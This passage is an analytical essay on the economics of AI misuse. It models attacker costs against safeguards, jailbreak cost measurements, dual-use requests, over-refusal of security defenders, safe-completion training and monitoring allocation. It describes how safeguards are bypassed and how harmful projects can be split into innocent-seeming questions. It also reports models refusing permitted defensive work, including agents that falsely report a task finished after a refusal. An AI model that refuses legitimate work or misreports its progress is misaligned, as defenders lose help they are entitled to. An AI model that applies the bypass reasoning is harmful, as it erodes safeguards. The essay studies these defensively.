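Florêncio and Herley (2013) use similar reasoning in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* to explain why so many known weaknesses cause so little harm. They cite a survey in which 20% of people had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet estimates suggest that fewer than 5% of users have their accounts hijacked each year.

Suppose that 1% of bank customers use their dog's name as a password, and that a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, attacking a million customers opens one account on average. If that account holds $100, and 100 criminals try this and share the proceeds, each can expect $1 for attacking a million people. Customers who use their dog's name are safe because too few others do the same for the attack to be worth running.

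Florêncio and Herley accept that when one attacker faces one defender in a zero-sum game, the defender should worry most about the weakest point, because the attack with the largest gain for the attacker causes the largest loss for the defender. When many attackers face many defenders, the most profitable attack need not exploit any particular person's weakest point, and many weak points go unused.

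Criminals can also ignore a workable attack because an easier one is available. Researchers found a serious flaw in the system that checks PINs on European payment cards. Florêncio and Herley point out that thieves had no need to exploit it, because European shops also accepted American cards, which lacked that protection.

### What a refusal prevents

The same comparison applies to an attacker who wants a language model's help. Their expected profit is *pG* − *c* − *s*, where *p* is the chance that the scheme succeeds with the model, *G* is the gain from success and *c* is the running cost. The last term, *s*, is the expected cost of getting past the model's safeguards, including time, money and the risk of losing an account.

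The alternative is an outside option, such as another model, a search engine or hired help. It has its own chance of success *p*′ and cost *c*′, so it is worth *p*′*G* − *c*′. Giving up is worth 0. The attacker uses the protected model only if

*pG* − *c* − *s* > max(*p*′*G* − *c*′, 0).

A breakable safeguard is enough if getting past it takes more effort or money than the model's advantage over the attacker's next-best option is worth. The harm the safeguard prevents is the harm the attacker would have done with the model, minus the harm they do instead.

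The figures in this example are invented. A successful fraud campaign earns the fraudster $10,000 and costs the victims $12,000, because they also lose time and pay fees. The first row assumes that the protected model has no safeguards yet.

| Fraudster's choice | Chance of success | Running cost | Expected profit | Victims' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected model | 50% | $1,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
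| Open-weight model | 40% | $1,500 | $2,500 | $4,800 |
| Hired writers | 30% | $2,500 | $500 | $3,600 |
| Give up | – | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If getting past a safeguard costs the fraudster $1,000, their profit falls to $3,000, but they keep using the model and the victims lose as much as before. If it costs $2,000, the fraudster makes more with the open-weight model and switches. The victims' expected loss then falls from $6,000 to $4,800, so the safeguard prevents $1,200 of harm. A developer who counted it as preventing all $6,000 would overestimate its benefit by a factor of five.

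A fraudster with a good outside option is easier to drive away, but driving them away prevents less harm. If the fraudster had no outside option, the safeguard would have to cost them more than $4,000 to stop the campaign, and would then prevent the full $6,000 in harm.

Several developers acting together can also reduce harm by more than the sum of what each would achieve alone. If only the open-weight model became useless for fraud, the harm would not change, because this fraudster prefers the protected model. If only the protected model became useless, the harm would fall by $1,200. If both did, the fraudster would hire writers and the harm would fall by $2,400.

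The $1,000 safeguard deters many attackers with less to gain, even though anyone willing to spend $1,000 can get past it. With the same success rates and running costs, fraudsters who would earn between $2,000 and $3,750 from a successful campaign give up, because they would now lose money with either model. Those who would earn between $3,750 and $5,000 switch to the open-weight model. Only those who would earn more than $5,000 pay the extra cost and keep using the safeguarded model.

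Refusal can also make things worse if the attacker turns to a more destructive alternative, or moves from a company that would have noticed the scheme to one that would not. Anthropic could investigate the dating-app studio and warn other companies only because the studio was using Claude.

### What it costs to get past a safeguard

Testers have begun to measure something close to *s*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that its testers found one for every system they examined. Davies gives further timings in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026) reports a later one. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security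 Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost in dollars.

| Source | What the testers attacked | Cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes for the older, over 7 hours for the newer |
| Davies | One model, two areas of misuse | About 5 hours for biology, 10 minutes for other harmful requests |
| Davies | Recent models from different companies | From about 30 minutes to 5 hours |
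| The Decoder | GPT-5.5, hacking | 6 hours |
| FAR.AI | Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 each |
| FAR.AI | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found below an estimated $14,000 |

A fortyfold increase in the effort an attack takes, from ten minutes to seven hours, could be decisive for someone who has to make a profit. It is irrelevant by the traditional standard, under which every system that AISI tested has failed. Developers can choose to make attacks harder. AISI found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack (*R*² = 0.097), and attributes differences in resistance mainly to how much effort companies put into their safeguards. Because companies concentrate their safeguards on biological weapons, a fraudster may face much weaker protection than the headline figures suggest.

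The cost of finding a universal jailbreak is paid only once, so how much it deters attackers depends on how many campaigns the jailbreak works for. In the example above, a $14,000 jailbreak that worked for only one campaign would deter every fraudster who expected to earn less than $135,000 from success. If it worked for ten campaigns, it would cost $1,400 for each and deter only those who expected less than $9,000. A $300 jailbreak would deter almost nobody, even if it worked for only one campaign. A developer that finds and fixes jailbreaks quickly can therefore deter attackers as effectively as one that makes them harder to find. After AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, though AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

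Attack success rates also have different implications when repeated attempts carry a penalty. The testing company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) reports that one attempt at getting help with chemical weapons succeeds 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent and carried no penalty, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts on the first model or 12 on the second, and would eventually succeed against either. If each failed attempt instead carried a 5% chance of a permanent ban, the chance of succeeding before being banned would fall to 22% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for Gemini 4 Neon. A modest risk of a ban therefore makes a real difference, provided that the attacker can't easily open another account.

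Attackers may also have to spend effort on more than one step. OpenAI describes the safeguards for GPT-5.6 as barriers along the whole chain of steps to severe harm, so that an attacker who completes one step should still fail later. An attacker who expects to fail at a late step has less reason to attempt the early ones.

Developers are starting to grade jailbreaks in similar terms. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to rate jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. Ease of use is part of *s*. The capability unlocked affects how much harm a safeguard prevents, but only to the extent that attackers can't get it elsewhere.

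Attackers can avoid a closed model's safeguards by using an open-weight model. In July 2026, AISI reported that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply remove its training to refuse, and its developer can't patch that copy afterwards. A closed model's safeguards may therefore delay attackers' access to a new level of hacking ability by only about half a year. AISI calls this kind of delay an adaptation buffer, and it helps only if defenders use the time to fix software and prepare.

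### How AI lowers the cost of attacks

Herley's reassuring conclusions depend on attacks being expensive, and AI is making many of them cheaper. Carlini and colleagues argued in May 2025, in *Large Language Models Unlock New Paths to Monetizing Exploits*, that this would change which targets are worth attacking. The blogger lucavauda, in *Failure got cheap*, summarises their simplified model:

value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit.

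When attacks are expensive to develop, only software with very many users is worth attacking. If a program has 1,000 users and an attacker could make $2 from each, a flaw that takes $20,000 of expert work to find and exploit is worthless to a criminal. If that work cost $50, the same flaw would yield a profit of $1,950. Thousands of obscure programs that were safe because nobody bothered to attack them could then become targets.

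The cost of finding flaws has fallen quickly. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* (2026) tested seven publicly available models on a critical flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The flaw was out of reach in May, but cost $43 to find in July and $4 in September. This is a single flaw, and Xint has an interest in alarming figures because it sells automated security testing. Other tests suggest the same trend, however. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports AISI's finding that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in much less than the roughly 20 hours a skilled human would need. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult simulated network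 AISI had built.

Language models may change fraud even more than hacking. Herley classed scams that involve long personal manipulation as non-scalable, because a person had to write to each victim. Most of that work was conversation, which a language model can supply at low cost, as Claude did for the dating-app studio in Anthropic's report.

The target-finding condition becomes easier to meet as attacks get cheaper. In Herley's example, the attacker needed one success in 20 attempts to break even, but a signal as good as a mammogram produced only one in 690. If each attempt became 35 times cheaper and a success still brought in the same amount, the attacker would need only one success in 700, so that signal would be good enough. If attempts became 500 times cheaper, the attacker would need only one in 10,000 and could break even by attacking people at random.

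Some costs will fall more slowly. A model that writes persuasive messages doesn't produce more money mules, and banks can still reverse transfers. Competition also limits profits, because many criminals with the same cheap tools will find the same victims, though this may not help the victims much. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, and a developer who spends $4 to find one before criminals do can remove the opportunity. This is more likely for Chrome than for an obscure, unmaintained program.

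Cheaper attacks also weaken existing safeguards. Suppose the protected model in the earlier example improves, and the fraudster's running cost falls from $1,000 to $200. The $2,000 safeguard used to drive them to the open-weight model. Now they would make $2,800 by staying and $2,500 by switching, so they stay. The developer has to keep raising the cost of misuse as the model becomes more useful, unless the alternatives improve just as quickly.

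### Where costs stop protecting anyone

Herley says that if attacks cost nothing, or the gain is unlimited, the profit condition rules out no attacks. The traditional model then applies again, and the defender can't safely neglect any attack.

Neither condition holds exactly, but some cases come close. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer pays very little for another attempt, and no provider can ban them. A $300 jailbreak is almost free to a criminal group that uses it for months. An attacker who wants to cause a catastrophe may value success so highly that no realistic cost would deter them.

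The analysis also covers only attackers who want money. Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers motivated by revenge, jealousy, curiosity or the desire for fame, as well as advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced hackers who pursue a chosen target over a long period. The analysis therefore leaves out several of the cases in Anthropic's report, including the spies and the lone activist. A government that spends $14,000 on a jailbreak doesn't have to earn the money back. A man who wants to harass a former partner isn't looking for profitable victims, and he won't move on to someone easier. The weakest point in that one victim's defences matters as much as the traditional model implies.

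Costs can still limit these attackers, because spies have budgets and harassers run out of time or patience. They also compare their alternatives, so the harm a refusal prevents still depends on what they would do instead. But a developer can't use the money these attackers stand to make to calculate when they would give up, and has to estimate how much they are willing to lose.

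## What should a model do when honest and malicious people ask the same thing?

A model should give the response whose benefits most exceed its harms across everyone who sends the request. That depends on how many of those people are malicious and how much damage an answer would let them do. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might send this request to repair the flaws, or a thief to exploit them.

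A request that both honest and malicious people make is dual-use, and it has no fixed harm label because the harm depends on the asker's intent. Many training rewards require a label anyway. If Self-RedTeam's judge labels a dual-use request harmful, the rewards favour a flat refusal over a careful general answer. If it labels the request benign, the rewards penalise refusal, however dangerous some of the askers are. A more accurate judge wouldn't solve this, because the text doesn't show the asker's intent.

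The same problem arises when nobody is a criminal. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model can't tell whether a question is the user's homework. It also can't tell whether the person in a requested intimate image has consented, so it can avoid making non-consensual images only by refusing to make any intimate images. They think that trade is worthwhile, but they find it hard to justify refusing to write any emails in order to stop phishing. The model knows equally little about the asker in both cases, but honest users lose more when it refuses to write emails.

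### A thousand people ask the same question

Suppose 1,000 people send the same request, of whom 990 are honest and 10 are malicious (all figures here are invented). The model can answer in full, give a general answer that leaves out the most usable details, or refuse. An honest user gains 1 unit of benefit from a full answer. A malicious user who gets one causes *H* units of harm beyond what they could have done without the model. If *H* = 50, the harm one malicious user does equals the benefit 50 honest users get from full answers.

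| Response | Gain to each honest user | Harm by each malicious user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | *H* | 990 − 10*H* |
| General answer | 0.7 | 0.1*H* | 693 − *H* |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full answer is best when *H* is below 33, because 990 − 10*H* is then greater than 693 − *H*. The general answer is best when *H* is between 33 and 693, and refusal is best when *H* is above 693, because 693 − *H* is then negative.

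A model that could only answer fully or refuse would switch from one to the other at *H* = 99, where both are worth 0. The general answer is worth 594 there, so it helps most where the choice between answering fully and refusing is hardest.

General answers are useful only if they cut the harm by a larger proportion than the benefit. If this general answer still let malicious users do 70% of the harm, its total would be 693 − 7*H*, which is never higher than the better of the other two totals. The model could do equally well by fully answering a random 70% of people and refusing the rest. Phishing emails come close to this case, since a vaguer email is less useful to both an honest office worker and a fraudster.

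A defender who assumes that every asker is malicious expects a loss of 1,000*H* from full answers and 100*H* from general ones, so it refuses at any positive *H*. If *H* is 20, it gives up a net benefit of 790 from full answers. A better estimate of *H* would not correct this error, because the defender is treating 990 honest askers as malicious.

The two thresholds move with the share of malicious askers:

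| Malicious askers per 1,000 | Full answer is best when *H* is below | Refusal is best when *H* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 6,993 |
| 10 | 33 | 693 |
| 100 | 3 | 63 |
| 500 | 0.33 | 7 |
| 1,000 | never | 0 |

Both thresholds are proportional to the number of honest askers per malicious asker. A developer who estimates that there are 100 malicious askers when there are only 10 will refuse a request with *H* = 500, even though a general answer would have been worth 193. Developers rarely know this ratio well, because they can learn little from the accounts they ban about everyone else who asked the same thing.

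This reasoning can also favour refusing. If one malicious user could do as much harm as a million full answers do good, even the general answer would be worth giving only when honest askers outnumbered malicious ones by more than about 143,000 to 1. For questions close to biological weapons, a developer could reasonably refuse almost everyone.

### People with mixed motives

Dividing users into honest and malicious hides differences among the honest ones. A novelist who asks how a poisoner might escape detection wants a believable scene, and a general answer is usually enough for that. A hospital toxicologist with a similar question may need the details. If the two groups are equal in size, the gain of 0.7 from a general answer could be the average of 0.95 for novelists and 0.45 for toxicologists. The thresholds would be the same, but a policy of giving general answers would serve the novelists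 well and the toxicologists badly.

Curious people and people who test a model's limits have interests that conflict with the developer's, because they want the model to reveal something it is supposed to withhold, but they don't plan to use the information. They can still cause harm by accident. Guru and colleagues describe a beginner who unintentionally produces a dangerous tool.

In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed people in China whose work involves trying to make generative models fail, so that their employers or clients can find harms before the public does. Some worked inside technology companies, and others were university researchers, contractors or experts on government projects. They would look like attackers to anyone who saw only their prompts. Ren and colleagues also note that threat models are harder to write when they must cover harm to or by users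 who mean no harm, because the risk then depends on context that is hard to predict. Their interviews cover professionals, and there is much less evidence about why members of the public try to get past refusals. A developer who counts every such attempt as an attack will probably overestimate the share of malicious askers, but it's hard to say by how much.

Aims can also change. Someone might ask how ransomware works out of curiosity, lose their job a month later and decide to use what they learned. No single label for the first question could be right on both dates. If the change happens within a conversation, the model may see signs of it. According to Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's policy is for GPT-5 to refuse once a user clearly states a harmful aim, even if the information is general enough to give to anyone else.

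### How often models refuse honest people

Early tests of over-refusal, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, consist mainly of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They can show that a model reacts to alarming words, as in Al Hasan and Biswas's OR-Bench results. But each prompt has a single correct label, so the tests don't cover requests that are harmless from one person and dangerous from another.

Security work is full of such requests, because people who defend computers have to study the tools that attackers use. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) examines 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of American students defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender with permission to do the work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the time, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%, for an overall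 rate of 12.2%. All three models date from 2024, so the rates don't describe current products.

Refusals were most common in some of the most urgent work:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading system logs | 0% |

Campbell and colleagues count a response as a refusal if it declines, with or without an explanation, or gives only generic guidance without usable details. Such guidance resembles the general answer in the 1,000-asker example. The refusal rates therefore measure how often defenders failed to get full help, including cases where they got generic guidance.

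The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts. But they were responding to more than keywords. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. A classifier that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt scored 0.827, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used only the presence of attack-related words and claims of permission scored 0.572. The models seem to have learned to refuse more often when a prompt's meaning is broadly similar to that of a harmful request, as it is in much of a defender's ordinary work.

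Surprisingly, models refused more often when users said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of prompts with statements such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of prompts without them. The rate reached 50% when a prompt also contained attack-related words, but that figure must come from a small group, since the overall rates imply that only about one prompt in 20 contained such words. Removing the claims of permission lowered refusals on the same tasks from 21.8% to 13.7%. If the researchers reworded only the prompts that a model had already refused, some of this drop could come from giving the model a second try.

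Campbell and colleagues treat the effect of these claims as a failure, and for the students it was one. But malicious people can also claim permission. Suppose that 5% of the honest askers in the example do so, and 50% of the malicious ones. About 50 honest people and 5 malicious ones then make the claim, a ratio of 10 to 1 instead of 99 to 1. Among these people, the full answer is best only when *H* is below about 3, and refusal is best above about 69, so a model would be right to become more cautious after the claim. Whether real models are right to do so depends on how often each group makes such claims, which can't be learned from the competition because everyone in it was honest.

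Over-refusal also harms defenders more than attackers. Campbell and colleagues point out that an attacker can choose a model without safeguards, while a defender who works for a company often has to use an approved one. They expect the problem to be worse for automated defenders. A person can rephrase a question, but an agent that gets a refusal while responding to a break-in may leave the system exposed and report that it has finished. An agent's instructions are also likely to state that it has permission, and in this study stating permission was associated with more refusals.

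### Rewarding the response instead of labelling the prompt

OpenAI's safe-completion training tries to avoid guessing what the user intends. Yuan and colleagues first train a model on examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational details, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each response with

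*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, each between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a safer way to reach the user's goal. A serious breach of OpenAI's content policy makes *s* equal to 0, and a minor one lowers it.

Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness score of *h* = 1 and a perfectly safe general answer has *h* = 0.7. The general answer's reward is 0.7 and the full answer's reward equals its safety score, so the model should answer fully only if that score is above 0.7. When asked the fireworks question that o3 had answered in full, GPT-5 withheld the figures, pointed to safety standards and licensed professionals, and offered to draft questions for the supplier.

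The reward still depends on a judgement about the people asking, because somebody has to decide how unsafe each answer is. In the 1,000-asker example, the safety score of the full answer should drop below 0.7 when *H* passes 33, or at a lower *H* if more askers are malicious. OpenAI's policy for wrongdoing is based on whether a response would make a harmful act materially easier. That standard tracks *H* fairly well but doesn't account for the share of malicious askers, so two answers that would help a criminal equally could get the same score even if one question came mostly from students and the other mostly from criminals.

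The formula also limits the penalty for a disaster. A full answer with a 90% chance of *s* = 1 and a 10% chance of *s* = 0 scores 0.9 on average and beats the general answer, whether the failure would be embarrassing or catastrophic. In the 1,000-asker example, though, the loss grows with *H* without limit. Safe-completion training therefore needs a judge that very rarely gives the most dangerous answers a high safety score, or other safeguards that catch those answers.

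Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, more than half of them about wrongdoing, with four responses to each. They compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, one trained on safe completion and the other on refusal. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. According to an automated grader, the safe-completion model was safer than the refusal model on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones.

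Human reviewers then compared responses to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behaviour. They did not know which model had written which response, and they judged safety for themselves instead of applying OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful than its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Experimental, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
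| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The experimental pair is better evidence about the method because nothing else differed. The results suggest that safe completions make a model considerably more helpful without making it less safe. Automated helpfulness scores rose most on malicious prompts, by more than 1 point on a 4-point scale. Much of that gain probably comes from more informative refusals, since a bare refusal scores 1 and general safety advice scores 2.

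Mistakes also became less severe. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. But a model that says more has more opportunities to say something it shouldn't, and the experimental model did become slightly less safe on malicious prompts about wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues think this reflects lower-severity failures.

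None of these tests measures how much a general answer helps someone who wants to cause harm. The method's limits depend on that proportion, which is 0.1 in the example. When even a general answer would be too dangerous, a developer can still improve the refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the model's decision to refuse but adds explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Finding out who is asking

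A developer can also look for information outside the text of the request. Economists use the term screening for arrangements that lead people of different types to reveal themselves. Anyone can claim to have permission, so the claim doesn't help with screening, but proof of identity can help because it is easy for a security professional to provide and risky for a criminal who needs to stay anonymous.

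The leading developers now screen people who want help with security work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three levels, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which grew out of the Trusted Access pilot of February 2026, has two.

| Level | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws |
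| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attempts to break into systems, building attack tools for tests |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Reviewing code, analysing malicious software, responding to incidents |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised tests and vulnerability research |

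Anthropic's programme includes its restricted Mythos models. In June 2026, Anthropic released the first pair, Mythos 5 and the public Fable 5. It described them as the same underlying model, with the safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos 5. A verified defender and a member of the public can therefore ask the same model the same question and get different answers. Even verified users may not use it for extortion, election interference or the mass destruction of data, and Anthropic also prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent.

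OpenAI has gone further and trained separate models for security work. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also built working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Both the gain to honest users and *H* are clearly large here. OpenAI is initially offering the model only to a small group of approved customers. Google's Fairwind programme gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual restrictions on hacking.

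In the 1,000-asker example with *H* = 100, the best single policy is to give everyone a general answer, which is worth 593. Screening can improve on this. If the developer can verify 300 of the honest users and answer them in full, each gains another 0.3, and the total rises by 90 to 683. But if one malicious user also gets through, that person does 100 units of harm instead of 10, which cancels the entire gain.

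The programme does better if it attracts the people who most need details. If the 300 verified users are specialists who each gain only 0.45 from a general answer, full answers add 165 in total, which outweighs the harm from one impostor but not from two. At *H* = 1,000, the harm from a single impostor would exceed the value of full answers to all 300. This is a good reason to make the checks stricter as the permitted work becomes more dangerous, which both companies do.

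### What verification costs

Screening excludes some honest people. Individuals, however skilled, can apply only for the lowest level at either company. For Red Team Access, Anthropic expects a security firm to have a recognised accreditation, a recent credit for finding a flaw, or membership in one of the main industry bodies. A small firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A new firm with capable staff might have to wait a year.

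Other people are excluded because of where they live or whom they serve. According to an October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers the local legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or compel access to them. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable signs of risk, but they apply to whole groups, and an honest applicant can do little to change them. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff cannot override a failed verification. The company also had to remove some individual users' access and ask them to reapply after a technical error in its verification process.

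Verification also takes time. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, but high demand currently makes the waits longer. A company can't wait that long during a break-in, so verification helps mainly those who applied before they needed it. Anthropic has also tried to reach some defenders with less money. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for work on open-source security.

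Verified users also give up some privacy. Anthropic may ask an individual for a government photo ID and a live selfie, and it normally keeps participants' data to look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that traffic on those models must be kept for 30 days, and warns that safety monitoring is now close to potential government visibility. A security firm's prompts may describe unpatched vulnerabilities in its clients' systems, which would make the stored records valuable to a thief.

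Thieves may also want the accounts themselves, because a stolen account comes with its owner's good reputation. According to a headline on the trade site VKTR, an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's most dangerous model days after its launch. Developers have therefore tightened their requirements. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to have a physical security key, which is much harder to steal remotely than a password. Anthropic requires organisations to replace their software's digital keys at least every seven days, and Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys from December 15, 2026. These measures reduce the number of impostors but make verification more expensive for small organisations and individuals.

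Verification is least effective against harmful projects made up of innocent-looking requests. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about biology in general. They make a similar point about propaganda, citing research on vaccine hesitancy that found true but misleading content had about 50 times the impact of false content on social media. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate summaries of the news and add misleading context afterwards.

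Suppose complete instructions for a project would let each of 10 malicious users do 5,000 units of harm. If 990 honest people also ask for them, refusal is clearly best. Now suppose the project breaks down into ten ordinary questions, each responsible for a tenth of the harm, and 100,000 honest people ask each one. For each question, a full answer is worth 100,000 − 10 × 500 = 95,000, compared with 69,500 for a general answer. The model should answer all ten questions in full, even though the malicious users can then complete their project.

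The model can do better only if someone looks at the ten questions together. If only 50 honest people ask all ten, they outnumber the malicious users by just 5 to 1, and the best response is to refuse the last answer to anyone who has already asked the other nine questions. To notice the combination, a developer has to keep records of what each account has asked, including those of people who never applied for special access. Even then, the developer will miss a project if the user asks another company's model some of the questions.

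## What changes if the defender commits first and attackers have their own goals?

If attackers have their own goals, a defender that commits first can steer them towards the crimes that do the least damage. But it has to know what they want, and a wrong guess can leave it much worse off than if it had prepared for the worst case. The idea comes from physical security, where police forces and coastguards use it to decide where to send limited patrols. Researchers call the underlying model a Stackelberg security game.

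### Targets, coverage and payoffs

In the version that Korzhyk and colleagues study, an attacker picks one target from a list, and the defender has too few guards to cover them all. The defender first commits to covering each target *i* with probability *cᵢ*. The attacker learns these probabilities before choosing a target, but doesn't know where the guards will be on the day.

Each target has four payoffs. The defender has one payoff if a guard covers the target when the attacker strikes (*Dᵢ*ᶜ) and another if no guard does (*Dᵢ*ᵘ), and the attacker has two of their own (*Aᵢ*ᶜ and *Aᵢ*ᵘ). An attack on target *i* gives the two players these average payoffs:

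defender: *cᵢDᵢ*ᶜ + (1 − *cᵢ*)*Dᵢ*ᵘ

attacker: *cᵢAᵢ*ᶜ + (1 − *cᵢ*)*Aᵢ*ᵘ

Covering a target must help the defender and hurt the attacker, but the two effects can differ in size. Korzhyk and colleagues, who report that deployed security games are not zero-sum, give an example in which the players' interests partly coincide:

| | Target 1, covered | Target 1, uncovered | Target 2, covered | Target 2, uncovered |
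|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Attacker | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the attacker switches from target 1 to target 2, both the attacker and the defender gain, wherever the guards are. This can't happen in a zero-sum game. Similarly, a developer might be glad if a criminal gave up attacks on hospitals for a more profitable kind of advertising fraud.

The usual solution is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The defender chooses its odds knowing that the attacker will respond by choosing the target with the highest expected utility. If several targets tie, the attacker chooses the one the defender would prefer. This rule favors the defender, but Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the defender can usually give the attacker a definite reason to choose that target by shifting its odds very slightly.

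To find this equilibrium, the defender needs to know the attacker's payoffs, while the attacker only has to observe the defender's odds of choosing each action. If the two players choose at the same time, a Nash equilibrium requires the attacker to know the defender's payoffs as well. Korzhyk and colleagues think this added assumption is much harder to justify in practice, and suggest that this may be why deployed systems use the Stackelberg model.

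### Splitting one unit of monitoring

Suppose a developer has one team of investigators, which can watch for either fraud or sabotage on any given day. An attack of the kind the team is watching for fails, and both sides get 0. The other payoffs, which are invented, are these:

| Unmonitored attack | Attacker gains | Developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 3 | 1 |
| Sabotage | 2 | 10 |

If the team watches for fraud on a share *c* of days, the attacker gains 3(1 − *c*) on average from fraud and 2*c* from sabotage. When *c* is at most 0.6, fraud gains the attacker at least as much as sabotage, so the attacker commits fraud and the developer loses 1 − *c* on average. When *c* is above 0.6, the attacker switches to sabotage and the developer loses more than 6. The developer therefore does best by watching for fraud on 0.6 of days and sabotage on 0.4, which is the Stackelberg split and gives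 an average loss of 0.4.

The developer spends most of its monitoring time on fraud, the less harmful crime, and watches for sabotage just often enough to make fraud the better choice for attackers.

A developer might instead use the zero-sum model, which assumes that the attacker only wants to do harm and so gains exactly what the developer loses. The developer would then make the average losses from the two crimes equal by setting 1 − *c* = 10*c*. The resulting split is 1/11 on fraud and 10/11 on sabotage, and the developer loses about 0.91 whichever crime the attacker chooses.

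| Split | Loss if the attacker wants profit | Loss if the attacker wants to do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg: 0.6 on fraud, 0.4 on sabotage | 0.4 | 6 |
| Zero-sum: 1/11 on fraud, 10/11 on sabotage | 0.91 | 0.91 |

If the attacker wants profit, assuming a zero-sum game more than doubles the developer's loss compared with using the Stackelberg split. But if the developer uses the Stackelberg split and the attacker turns out to want harm, the attacker chooses sabotage and the loss is 6.

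Small errors about the attacker's payoffs can be just as harmful. If unmonitored sabotage is actually worth 2.2 to the attacker instead of 2, its expected value under the Stackelberg split is 1.32, compared with 1.2 for fraud. The attacker then chooses sabotage, and the developer's expected loss again jumps to 6. The developer can protect itself by watching for fraud only half the time. This raises its expected loss from 0.4 to 0.5, but the attacker then prefers fraud unless unmonitored sabotage is worth more than 3.

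### What carries over from the zero-sum model

Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in a security game where both players choose at the same time, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly its minimax strategies. They replace the defender's payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's, which makes the game zero-sum. This changes how much the defender gains from covering each target, but rescaling the probability of an attack on each target cancels the change. The defender then has the same incentives to move a guard as before, so the same probabilities of guarding each target are in equilibrium in both games.

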